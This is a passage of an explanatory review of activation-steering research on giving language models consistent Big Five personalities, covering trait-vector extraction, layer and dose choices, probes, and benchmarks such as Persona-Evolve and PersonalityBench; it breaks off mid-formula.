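# Testing whether activation steering keeps a language model's personality consistent in multi-turn dialogue

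## Personality traits, activations and steering: the basics

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, while leaving its weights, the parameters set by training, unchanged. Researchers have used it to influence refusals, made-up facts and personality. For example, adding a vector associated with extraversion makes the model's replies more outgoing. It is harder to establish whether a personality assigned this way stays consistent over a conversation, because topics and moods change, and a character who sounds the same throughout soon seems unnatural.

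*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this purpose, Persona-Evolve, with 800 dialogue scenarios. One of its characters is Marcus Johnson, a chef who now runs a food truck and contends with bad weather, failing equipment, rising food costs and permits. In one scenario, a representative of the local food truck association invites him to weekly meetups and joint marketing events while his queue is growing and he has not started on tomorrow's prep. According to the benchmark, he should sound overwhelmed but respectful.

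Without steering, the model wrote a courteous, well-ordered reply that thanked the representative, listed the benefits of joining and then mentioned "a bit of a crunch right now" as a reason to wait. A reader would not guess from it that the man was struggling. With steering, the same model began "Yeah, yeah, I hear you", complained about the generator and the health inspector, and found it "tough to commit right now". Both replies put off the decision, so they differ almost entirely in manner. Feng and colleagues produced this difference by suppressing conscientiousness, the trait of being organised and disciplined, inside the model. To judge such a result, we need to know what suppressing a trait inside a model means, and what would count as evidence of success beyond one pair of replies that the researchers chose as an illustration.

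### Inside the model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, it computes how likely each possible next token is given all the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. The computation runs through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, typically a few thousand in a small model. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. The list is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the activations at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

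Since every layer adds to the same list, a researcher with access to the model can add to it too. Steering does exactly this. The researcher picks a layer *l* and, while the model is writing, changes the activation *h* at that layer:

*h*ₗ ← *h*ₗ + α*v*ₗ

Here *v*ₗ is a trait vector, a list of numbers of the same length as the activation. Researchers usually obtain it by averaging the activations behind responses that show a trait and subtracting the average for responses that do not. The steering coefficient α sets the strength of the steering. A positive value strengthens the trait, a negative value suppresses it, and zero leaves the model unchanged. Later layers work from the altered activation, so steering influences the choice of every token that follows.

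Marcus comes from the system prompt rather than from a vector. The system prompt is text the model receives before the conversation, and it describes the character the model should play. In Persona-Evolve, the vanilla and steered models get the same persona prompt, and the steered model also gets the steering vectors. The comparison therefore measures what steering adds to a prompt, not whether steering alone can produce a character.

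### Traits, emotions and personas

Most of this research describes personality with the Big Five, a psychological model with five dimensions whose initials spell OCEAN. Each dimension is a continuum between two poles. Feng and colleagues extracted a vector for each pole, ten in all.

| Dimension | High pole | Low pole |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Inventive: likes novelty, abstract ideas and change | Consistent: likes routine, tradition and familiar solutions |
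| Conscientiousness | Dependable: plans ahead, keeps order, minds the details | Careless: improvises, adapts, worries little about details |
| Extraversion | Outgoing: talkative, assertive, seeks company | Solitary: reserved, introspective, prefers time alone |
| Agreeableness | Compassionate: trusting, cooperative, values harmony | Self-interested: competitive, sceptical, blunt |
| Neuroticism | Nervous: anxious, reacts strongly to stress | Calm: even-tempered, composed under pressure |

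Two of these labels can mislead. "Consistent" here means fond of routine rather than likely to stay in character. "Careless" is defined more mildly than the word suggests, which fits Marcus, who came across as scattered rather than negligent.

A chat model already leans strongly towards some traits before any steering. Feng and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to score their unsteered test model's answers out of 100. The answers scored 96.1 for calm, 93.5 for dependable and 90.8 for compassionate, but only 13.0 for nervous and 2.8 for careless. Feng and colleagues suspect that training for reliability and safety explains the pattern. Given these scores, it is unsurprising that the model portrayed an overwhelmed man as composed, even when the prompt described his troubles.

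"Overwhelmed" is an emotion rather than a trait, so it is not in the table. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* treats traits as habitual ways of thinking, feeling and acting that hold over time and across relevant situations. Psychologists use "state" for the same content over a shorter period, so a person can be in an extraverted state for an hour. By that article's estimates, only 18 to 33 percent of the variation in momentary Big Five states is between people, and the rest is within the same person from one moment to the next.

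One influential view defines a trait as a distribution of states. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* explains that someone high in extraversion need not be outgoing on every occasion, but should be outgoing more often than an introvert with the same opportunities. Any single moment is weak evidence about the trait. For extraversion, a report of one state correlates with the trait at only about .21.

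A persona includes more than traits. In Persona-Evolve, it has a name, a role, a background and three or four behavioural tendencies. Marcus could keep all his traits and still break the persona, for instance by forgetting that he owns the truck.

The Marcus case mixes personality traits with emotional states. Feng and colleagues changed a trait to produce an emotion, and their measure of trait adherence can be applied to either kind of target. The model may therefore score highly for showing Marcus's lasting character or only his mood at the time.

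### Three ways to assign a personality

Developers can write a personality into the prompt, fine-tune the model (continue its training on suitable examples, which changes the weights) or steer its activations. Prompting requires almost no resources and works on any model, but Feng and colleagues regard its effects as unstable. Fine-tuning gives strong results but requires a new round of training for each personality. Steering needs no such training, and a developer can adjust it between replies by changing α. However, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Static Personas* that both prompting and existing steering methods are unstable and offer limited control. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) warn in *From Representations to Behaviors* that vectors made by subtracting averages can strongly disturb the text a model generates. All three groups were recommending their own methods, which may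 have made them more critical of the alternatives.

Unlike prompting, steering also requires reading and changing activations during generation, which outsiders cannot do through a commercial service that returns only text. Researchers therefore work with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Feng and colleagues used models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Wei and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Zhang and colleagues with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) used only prompts in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, so they could use OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2. A company can steer its own closed model, but the results of these three steering studies come from small models, and it is not obvious that they carry over to much larger ones.

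### What consistency means in psychology

If steering made Marcus sound frazzled, it would be a poor result for him to sound just as frazzled when a regular customer stopped by to praise the food. A dialogue test has to reward both consistency and change that suits the character, so it needs some account of which changes are in character. Psychologists spent much of the twentieth century studying the same problem in people.

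Early researchers found less consistency than they had hoped for when they tested whether a conscientious child is more conscientious than other children in almost every situation. A 1929 study of extraversion by Theodore Newcomb used daily records of how 51 boys at a summer camp behaved in 21 situations. The average correlation across situations was about 0.14. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) recalls that his 1968 monograph *Personality and Assessment* reviewed decades of such findings and concluded that the field had been looking for stability in the wrong places. Many colleagues read the book as an attack on the idea of personality itself. The most common response was to average each person's behaviour over many situations, which reveals stable differences between people but treats everything else as error.

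Mischel thought that the averaging discarded the interesting information. He imagined two men with the same average level of aggression. One is aggressive toward people he has power over and friendly to those who have power over him, and the other does the reverse. Hardly anyone who knew both men would call them alike.

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, presented evidence that such patterns are real from another summer camp, for children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded behaviour in five kinds of situation: a peer teased or threatened the child, a peer made a friendly approach, or an adult gave praise, a warning or a time out. The researchers then expressed each child's behaviour relative to the group's norm for that situation, to remove the effect of some situations provoking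 everybody. If the remaining variation were only noise, the correlation between a child's profiles from two separate sets of occasions would average zero.

It averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk. Child 9 was far more aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive when a peer was friendly and not particularly so after a warning. Mischel and Shoda call these if-then profiles and regard them as a kind of behavioural signature.

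The correlations are modest, and .19 indicates only a weak signature. Other work suggests that a person's pattern across situations matters about as much as their average. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* describes a study of Dutch and Italian students in which the person, the situation and the combination of the two each accounted for about 12 percent of the variance in Big Five traits. In a replication that added reports from peers, the combination and the person accounted for about 20 percent each.

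Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed observations of 63 college students. Students who considered themselves consistent in their conscientiousness behaved no more consistently across situations than their classmates did. But their if-then profiles were much more stable, with an average correlation near .5, compared with a trivial correlation for the other students. This stability may be roughly what people mean when they call somebody consistent.

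### Three questions for a test

Situations also affect the personality that readers perceive in a language model. Nagao and colleagues generated 1,080 ten-turn dialogues in English, and as many in Japanese, while varying the trait in the prompt, the speaker's role (chat partner, salesperson or customer) and the expressive style. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated the speaker's personality. In the English dialogues with no prescribed style, the role accounted for about 42 percent of the variance in openness, and the instruction to be open for about 25 percent. For neuroticism, the instruction accounted for about 93 percent. Salespeople received rather similar ratings unless the prompt asked for a neurotic one. The study had no human ratings to check these against, although a second model judge agreed with them moderately to strongly. If the ratings are right, a low openness score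 from a single scene may reflect the speaker's role more than its personality.

Wei and colleagues found a comparable pattern inside the models when they identified the neurons that respond most to a personality prompt and compared their activity across topics. At the extreme, activity differed about as much between two topics within one trait as between two separate traits. The neurons may be responding to the topic as well as the trait, so this is weaker evidence about personality than it first appears. Still, it supports their warning that an agent built on fixed traits can show "superficial consistency" and respond badly when the situation changes. *PTCBENCH* (2026) likewise criticises earlier studies for assessing mostly static expressions of personality.

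Evidence about steering is easier to weigh if one asks separately whether the trait appears, whether it fits the situation and whether it lasts.

The easiest thing to test is whether the trait appears. A researcher asks the model the same questions with and without steering, and a judge scores how strongly each answer shows the trait. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a severe intervention may leave only a few answers coherent enough to score, so they report the share of valid answers alongside the trait score.

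Judging whether the trait fits requires a standard for each situation. Zhang and colleagues draw on the psychologist Gordon Allport's idea that different acts can express the same trait. For example, agreeableness may mean reassurance in one setting and a compromise in another. Persona-Evolve sets an expected emotion and style of reply for every scenario in advance as its standard. The verdict depends on those expectations, and another writer might have expected Marcus, after years of broken generators, to react calmly to the invitation.

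It takes several turns to test whether a trait lasts, because a model may begin in character and then slide back toward its default manner, a change researchers call persona drift. The single exchange with Marcus therefore cannot show whether the trait lasts. Persona-Evolve as a whole gives each persona eight scenarios of one turn each, which is enough to follow a character through several changes of mood but short for detecting drift. The design also does not call for repeated samples of the same kind of situation, which Mischel and Shoda needed to tell a stable profile from noise.

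A model can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. If it is steered strongly and constantly toward nervousness, it might show the trait in every reply of a long conversation but portray Marcus very poorly on a good day. A model might also match the expected mood in all eight scenarios without having any lasting character.

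## Extracting a trait vector and checking its effect

Testing whether a trait lasts through a conversation only makes sense once a vector can produce it in a single answer. Several groups build their vectors with a procedure from *Persona Vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in 2025. They used it on a few undesirable habits, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making up facts. Feng and colleagues applied it to the high and low ends of each Big Five personality trait.

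### From a description to a vector

The procedure starts with a written description of one trait, such as extraversion. A large language model (Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet) turns the description into five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a scoring rubric. One prompt in each pair is an instruction to show the trait, and the other is an instruction to suppress it. The questions are meant to draw out answers that reveal the trait. For extraversion, one could be about plans for a free weekend. The researchers use twenty of the questions to extract the vector and hold back the other twenty to check it.

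The model to be steered then answers the extraction questions under each prompt. Five prompts of each kind and twenty questions give a hundred answers with the trait and a hundred without it, if the model answers each question once under each prompt. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) applied the procedure to 50 behaviours they chose themselves, using 200 such examples for each.

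While the model writes, the researchers record its activations at every layer. They average over the tokens of each answer, which leaves one list of numbers per answer and layer, then average over the answers in each group and subtract. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the result as

*v*ₗ = (1/|D⁺|) Σ *h*ₗ(*x*) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ *h*ₗ(*x*)

Here D⁺ is the set of answers that show the trait, D⁻ is the set of answers that do not, and |D⁺| and |D⁻| are their sizes. The term *h*ₗ(*x*) is the average activation at layer *l* over the tokens of answer *x*. The first sum runs over D⁺ and the second over D⁻.

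Both groups answer the same questions, so activations related to the questions' topics, such as weekends or colleagues, appear in both averages and cancel out. Anything that regularly accompanies the trait remains. If the outgoing answers are also longer and full of exclamation marks, the vector will contain some of that too. A trait vector therefore represents whatever the prompts meant to elicit the trait actually brought out, so the quality of the prompts matters. When Feng and colleagues used a Qwen model of about a billion parameters instead of Claude to write the prompts, the steered model's score on a single-question benchmark fell from 9.60 to 8.93 out of 10, a real drop but a smaller one than the change of prompt-writing model might suggest.

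The researchers use the contrasting prompts only to extract the vector. To steer the model, they give it a question without any instruction to be outgoing and add α*v*ₗ to its activations as it writes.

### An example with three numbers

As a simplified example, suppose a model's activations contain three numbers instead of a few thousand. The model answers two questions, one about the weekend and one about work. It answers each question twice, first in an outgoing way and then in a reserved way.

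| Manner | Weekend question | Work question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | (3, 5, 1) | (5, 1, 1) | (4, 3, 1) |
| Reserved | (1, 5, 2) | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 3, 2) |

The trait vector is (4, 3, 1) − (1, 3, 2) = (3, 0, −1). The middle number depended only on the topic. It was 5 for the weekend and 1 for work in either manner, so it averaged 3 in both and the subtraction cancelled it.

Now the model gets a new question, and its activation at this layer is (2, 4, 2). With α = 1 the activation becomes (5, 4, 1), with α = 2 it becomes (8, 4, 0), and with α = −1 it becomes (−1, 4, 3). In the extraction answers the first number never went above 5. At α = 2 the later layers therefore receive an activation unlike any the model produced in those answers, and the effect on their output is hard to predict.

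Setting α = 1 adds the whole difference between the two averages, but we can't tell from α how outgoing the answer will sound. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures a separate response curve for every trait. The paper's own steering method is trained rather than a fixed vector, but it has the same problem. To get an average score of 60 out of 100 from a Qwen model, it needed a strength of 1.22 for evil, 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for making things up.

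### Choosing the layer

The procedure produces a vector for every layer, but steering at all of them is usually unnecessary. Feng and colleagues compared five of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each layer, they steered with each of the ten vectors in turn at α = 1, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers to the held-back questions from 0 to 100.

| Layer | Average of ten traits | Outgoing | Careless | Dependable |
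|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.5 | 48.3 | 3.6 | 93.9 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 9.0 | 94.1 |
| 15 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 15.6 | 93.8 |
| 20 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 93.7 |
| 25 | 56.7 | 63.9 | 17.5 | 94.0 |

Without steering, the ten scores average 49.4, so steering at layer 5 had almost no effect. Layer 20 worked best for eight of the ten traits, and scores for the other two, dependable and calm, barely changed at any layer. However, much of layer 20's lead over layer 15 comes from the trait careless. Without that trait, the lead shrinks from 14.5 points to about 8.

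Testing only five of the 28 layers is a coarse search. A later experiment by the same group scored each layer from 18 to 22. With the outgoing vector at α = 1, the scores were 80.9, 83.2, 85.0, 84.0 and 80.1, respectively. The peak is fairly broad, so choosing a layer one or two away from it would lower the score only slightly.

It is less clear why the peak lies there. Perhaps the early layers are still processing the meaning of the words, while near the end too few layers remain to turn a changed activation into different text. The layer test does not show whether this explanation is right, or where the peak lies in other models. Zeng and colleagues most often found that layer 20 worked best in Qwen3-8B, but layer 15 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, searched 14 models and generally found the strongest effects near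 the middle, at least for open-ended answers, but saw no clear pattern for questionnaires.

Blas and colleagues also object to comparing layers over a small fixed range of coefficients, because activations differ in scale between layers and the best setting may lie far outside that range. They measure α in units of half the gap between the two averages at each layer and raise it until the text is no longer fluent. In Feng and colleagues' formula, the size of the steering step at α = 1 also grows with the gap, so their comparison is less arbitrary than one using vectors of a standard length. However, it finds the best layer only for α = 1, and another layer might do better at a higher α.

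### Dose and response

With the layer settled, Feng and colleagues varied α and scored the answers again.

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
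| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Outgoing shows the clearest effect, with its score rising from 45.4 to 97.7 at α = 2 and falling to 23.2 at α = −1. The fall suggests that the direction of steering matters, because if any large disturbance made the answers livelier, steering in the opposite direction should have done so too.

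A more direct control is to steer the model along random directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used this control when steering three models towards admitting ignorance. On questions that the models got wrong and answered inconsistently (repeating their first answer in at most two of five further tries), the mean-difference vector raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effects on unrelated text raised it by 1 to 9 points. Since even random directions have some effect, a steering result without this control probably overstates the trait vector's own contribution. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their survey lacks this control.

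The scores rise unevenly. The nervous score rises 33 points in the first step and 51 in the second, while the careless score rises 81 and then 12. Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe the relationship as linear, based on a different measure, a 44-item Big Five questionnaire rewritten as scenarios, where the correlation between α and the score exceeded 0.9 for most traits. Such a correlation is a weak test of linearity, because the four careless scores in the table correlate with α at 0.93 even though they look more like a step than a line.

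Blas and colleagues have better evidence. For each of 130 combinations of model, trait and direction, covering 13 models, they tested ten evenly spaced steering strengths between zero and the strongest setting that kept the text fluent. A straight line accounted for at least 85 percent of the variance in 89 percent of the combinations, and for at least 95 percent in about half. The effect seems roughly linear within the fluent range.

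Outside that range, trait scores fall. Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B and found that scores rose, peaked at low to moderate values, and then fell as the answers lost coherence. Scores for personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner than those for cruder targets such as talking like a pirate. Feng and colleagues stopped at 2 and Blas and colleagues stopped at the limit of fluency, so neither group would have seen much of the decline. Bas and Novak also found almost no correlation (−0.045) across the 50 behaviours between how well a vector steers and the distance between its positive and negative examples. For now, the only way to find out how well a vector steers seems to be to apply it and read what the model writes.

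### Ceiling and resistance

Three rows of the table hardly respond to positive steering, and a fourth responds only weakly. They need different explanations.

The scores for dependable and calm start so close to the top of the scale that the judge could not register an increase in either trait. Compassionate has only slightly more room to rise. The vectors do work, since a coefficient of −1 lowers dependable to 68.9 and calm to 54.8. The idea that training produced the high starting scores was not measured, and Feng and colleagues call it a conjecture for dependable.

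Zeng and colleagues have some indirect support for that idea. They tested 53 traits in two models and called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering raised its score by no more than 10 points. For 17 traits that a therapist might show, they asked a psychologist who had not seen the steering results which ones were desirable. The psychologist chose seven, including all six traits that were natural in both models, so the models' defaults resemble what a developer would want. Neither study compared a model before and after the relevant training, which would test the idea directly.

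We should also expect the ceiling to limit the visible effect of steering in some directions. If the model's default is composed, organised and kind, steering has much more room to make a character frazzled, as with Marcus, than to make one steady.

The self-interested trait is harder to induce. Its score starts at 7.7 and reaches only 20.8 at α = 2. Feng and colleagues say this is because safety training actively prevents antisocial traits from appearing. They present this as confirmed, but it is an inference, like their account of the ceiling, and their own data give reason to doubt it. The careless score starts even lower, at 2.8, yet a single unit of α raises it to 83.8. They answer that safety training does not target carelessness directly. In another test, however, they steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards the same low pole of agreeableness, there labelled "antagonistic", and it scored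 4.75 out of 5. They cite that result as a success in overcoming alignment constraints. The two tests used different models, questions and judges, so the figures do not strictly conflict. But safety training can explain both only if it worked differently in the two models, which the experiments do not show.

A weak vector could produce the same low score. If the model doesn't write clearly selfish answers even when prompted to, the two averages will be close together and their difference will contain little selfishness. In an extreme case, Zeng and colleagues had nothing to average because gpt-oss-20b refused to write any "evil" examples. Safety training would still cause the low score in such a case, but it would do so by spoiling the extraction, not necessarily by making the model resist steering.

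Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, suggest another possible explanation. If a model already gives probability *q* to words expressing a concept, the immediate effect of a small push is proportional to √(*q*(1 − *q*)) and to two other factors. The expression is largest at *q* = 0.5 and drops to a fifth of its maximum at *q* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.99. This fits their experiments, where about 94.5 percent of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5 percent, as long as the text stayed fluent. The same relationship would then explain both the ceiling, where the concept is saturated, and the resistance, where it is nearly absent. However, the theory concerns the next word, while the judge scores whole answers. It also explains the result for "careless" no better than the safety explanation does.

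Traits that fully resist steering may be uncommon. Zeng and colleagues classed 28 of their 53 traits as steerable in Qwen3-8B, 24 as natural and one as intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 18, 29 and 5, excluding the trait "evil". They counted a trait as steerable if its score rose by at least 10 points, averaged over several layers. "Self-interested" gained 13 points at its best layer, so it might not have counted as intractable.

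### Detecting a trait and causing it

Besides subtracting averages, researchers can find a direction for a trait by training a probe, a simple classifier that estimates the trait from the activations. A linear probe learns a weight for each number in the activation. These weights also form a direction, which researchers can try using for steering.

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) extracted trait directions from Llama 3.3 70B. The model filled in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, which gave every character a set of scores and a self-description. The researchers then put the descriptions into prompts, recorded the activations and fitted a linear regression to predict the scores from them. The resulting directions detected the traits well, cleanly separating adjectives linked to the high and low ends of each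 trait, even though none of these adjectives had been used in the fitting.

The vectors worked less well for steering. When the model had to pick the five of ten statements that best described it, raising the steering coefficient moved its choices from introverted to extraverted. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, changing the coefficient made no difference. Frising and Balcells also read the model's open-ended answers and saw little change.

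The three-number model shows how a direction can predict a trait without controlling it. Suppose that over many answers, the first number averages 3 higher when the model is outgoing, with a variance of 9, and the third averages 1 lower, with a variance of only 0.1. When the numbers vary independently, Fisher's discriminant, a standard linear classifier, divides each difference by that number's variance. The result is (3/9, 0, −1/0.1), or about (0.33, 0, −10), which points almost entirely along the third number and is about 70 degrees from the trait vector (3, 0, −1).

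Relying on the third number makes sense for prediction, because a small steady signal is more reliable than a large noisy one. But the third number may only reflect a by-product of being outgoing, such as exclamation marks, while the later layers use the first number to determine what the model writes. Steering along the probe's direction would then change the third number without making the model more outgoing.

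Sadeghi and Becker turned this contrast into an experiment. With Δμ for the difference of the averages and Σ for the covariance within each group, they computed

*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ

for a range of values of λ (*I* is the identity matrix). A small λ takes full account of the covariance and gives something close to a probe, while a very large λ gives the plain difference of means. They compared all the directions at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text, so that none could win just by pushing harder.

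The best probes ranked a positive example above a negative one 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the difference of means. The difference of means was better at steering towards true answers, where the best probe had only 21 to 64 percent of its effect. The two steered about equally well towards positive sentiment. The size of the gap evidently depends on the concept, and Sadeghi and Becker did not test personality.

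The studies that did test persona traits mostly found that mean-difference vectors steered better than linear separators or probes. Jin and colleagues compared steering methods on evil, sycophancy and making things up, counting only settings that kept answers coherent. Mean-difference vectors reached average trait scores of 41.9, 64.0 and 68.2 in three models, and a linear separator reached 31.7, 58.6 and 50.2. *The Steerable Self* compares interventions on the Big Five in small Llama models, where adding a mean-difference vector raised the judge's scores by about 25 percent at the best layer and shifted traits in both directions. Steering with a probe did not shift behaviour reliably, and neither did directional ablation, which removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. Shafran and Geva found a possible reason in four other models, where mean-difference directions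 influenced the output 26 percent more than probe directions did for a step of the same length.

Blas and colleagues appear to have the most lopsided result, but it seems to depend far more on what the model was writing when they recorded its activations than on whether they subtracted averages or trained a classifier. They compared six kinds of vector, and in open-ended answers one mean-difference vector had the strongest effect in 89.5 percent of comparisons. The best of the four probes had the strongest effect in 2.1 percent. That mean-difference vector came from activations recorded while the model stated things like "I like to see the best in others". The probes came from activations recorded while it answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether such a statement described it. A second mean-difference vector also used the yes-or-no activations, and it had the strongest effect in only 1.2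 percent of comparisons, no better than the probes.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". They averaged the activations at the end of each kind of question and took the difference. The activations separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but adding the difference made the model refuse less and invent more. Because the vector came from the moment before the answer, it may have captured what the question was about and little of how a model declines to answer. Chen and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem by averaging over answers in which the model already displays the trait.

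A steering vector's quality is hard to judge from its geometry alone. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that probes for human values were almost perpendicular to the directions that steered, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09, and takes this as a sign that detection and control are separate. But any two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions. Galeone and colleagues found cosines near the chance level both for behaviours they could steer and for those they could not.

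Frising and Balcells' weak results in open-ended answers may be due more to their method than to anything about personality. They steered with regression weights and added them only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Feng and colleagues steer throughout the response. Blas and colleagues found that steering at every generated token works better than steering at every second one, and that steering less often works worse still.

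The other finding, that a character description cancelled the steering, is harder to dismiss because every steered response in Persona-Evolve comes with a persona prompt. The effect of steering may depend on whether the prompt and the vector agree. In Frising and Balcells' test, the model kept to the description even when the vector pushed towards introversion. With Marcus, the prompt described a man under stress and the vector pushed the same way. Blas and colleagues found that combining a personality prompt with a vector for the same trait worked better than either alone in 13 of 14 models. A vector might therefore reinforce a persona well but fail to move it against its description. The dose-response scores do not show whether this is so, because they come from isolated questions in which the model has no character to play.

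## Single-question tests of steered personality

Isolated questions are easy to run and can be used to test any method, so researchers often use them to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning. In *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) built PersonalityBench, which has about 90 questions for each Big Five trait. A typical question describes a situation and asks what you would do, for example whether you would lend a close friend the money you had saved for a holiday. They avoided questions like "What do you usually do at the weekend?" because people with different personalities may give similar answers. Five students checked a sample of the questions. For 90 to 99 percent of the sampled questions, depending on the trait, at least three of the students agreed that the question would separate people at opposite poles.

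### How PersonalityBench scores a trait

The model answers the questions twice, once steered towards the high pole of the trait and once towards the low pole. GPT-4o rates how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 1 to 5. For the low pole, Wei and colleagues subtract the rating from 6, so a very reserved answer scores 5 when the target is reserved. They add the averages for the two poles to get a score out of 10.

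This scale effectively starts at 6, the score for steering that has no effect. For example, if the judge gives the model's ordinary answers an average of 4 for extraversion, the high pole scores 4 and the low pole scores 6 − 4 = 2, for a total of 6. Any other starting average gives the same total. The published results are consistent with this, since no trait score in either group's tables is below 6.08. A score of 8.20 is therefore only a little more than halfway from no effect to the maximum.

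### Results on Llama-3-8B

The table compares seven methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two use only prompts: the simple prompt contains one adjective, such as "extraverted", and P² contains a detailed description of the trait written by ChatGPT. NPTI changes individual neurons, and PAS adjusts attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens). ActAdd adds a vector to the residual stream, as Feng and colleagues do, but derives it by contrasting opposing prompts. The last column gives the sum of the variances for a trait's two poles, averaged over the five traits.

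| Method | Agreeable-ness | Conscien-tiousness | Extra-version | Neuroti-cism | Openness | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.87 | 9.23 | 9.86 | 9.42 | 9.66 | 9.61 | 0.49 |
| Feng and colleagues' vectors | 9.69 | 9.26 | 9.45 | 9.79 | 9.81 | 9.60 | 0.74 |
| NPTI | 9.64 | 9.25 | 9.86 | 9.92 | 8.50 | 9.43 | 0.49 |
| P² | 9.68 | 9.24 | 9.46 | 9.54 | 9.21 | 9.43 | 0.83 |
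| Simple prompt | 9.72 | 9.24 | 9.50 | 7.18 | 6.31 | 8.39 | 0.96 |
| ActAdd | 8.20 | 6.61 | 8.84 | 8.90 | 8.52 | 8.20 | 2.10 |
| PAS | 6.48 | 6.69 | 7.57 | 6.98 | 6.93 | 6.93 | 1.71 |

Feng and colleagues emphasise that their vectors nearly match fine-tuning without any training. The vectors' lead over P², which uses a written description, is less impressive because it comes entirely from neuroticism and openness. On agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion, the two methods score within 0.02 of each other. The lead over NPTI depends on openness alone, and without that trait NPTI would be ahead, at 9.67 to 9.55.

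The comparison is also less controlled than it appears, because Feng and colleagues almost certainly reused Deng and colleagues' baseline figures, so only the 9.60 is new. They describe "a standardized experimental harness with uniform configuration across all baselines", which suggests that they ran every method themselves. But all 60 baseline figures in the table (a mean and a variance for each of six methods on five traits) match Deng and colleagues' published figures to the second decimal. Fine-tuning alone involves enough randomness to make such a match very unlikely in a new run. Wei and colleagues print the same figures for the five baselines they include.

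Because the comparison reuses published results, a gap of 0.17 may partly reflect differences in how the two groups generated or judged the answers. Feng and colleagues' breakdown by pole doesn't help, because its simple-prompt row adds up to P²'s totals, giving 9.54 for neuroticism instead of 7.18.

### Why variance is not consistency over time

Deng and colleagues treat low variance as a sign of a stable personality, and Feng and colleagues call their variance of 0.74 evidence of stable control. This variance measures how much the judge's ratings differ between questions. Each question starts a new conversation, so the model never has to maintain a trait across turns. A model could score 5 on every question and still lose the trait by the tenth turn of a real dialogue.

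Low variance isn't always desirable either. Child 9 from the summer camp study would look unstable on PersonalityBench because the child's aggression depended on the situation. A method can also have low variance because it fails on every question. On the SPBench test described below, ActAdd had the lowest variance of any method for conscientiousness (0.33), but its mean of 6.13 was barely distinguishable from no effect.

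Near the top of the scale, the mean almost determines the variance. If every answer scores 4 or 5 and the average for a pole is *m*, the variance must be (5 − *m*)(*m* − 4). NPTI's neuroticism score of 9.92 is an average of 4.96 per pole, which gives a variance of about 0.08 for the two poles together, close to the reported 0.07. For Feng and colleagues' vectors, the same calculation gives about 0.3, well below the reported 0.74, so some of their answers must have scored 3 or lower. Fine-tuning reached the same average with a variance of 0.49. The vectors therefore seem to work a little less evenly across questions than fine-tuning, though the difference could again come from the separate runs.

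### Steering neurons by topic

NPTI, Deng and colleagues' own method, works on smaller units than a trait vector. A neuron here is one unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, and it counts as active when its value is above zero. The model first answers a separate bank of questions, about 36,000 per trait, under descriptions of the high pole and the low pole. For each neuron, the researchers compute

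δ = Pr(active | high pole) − Pr(active | low pole)

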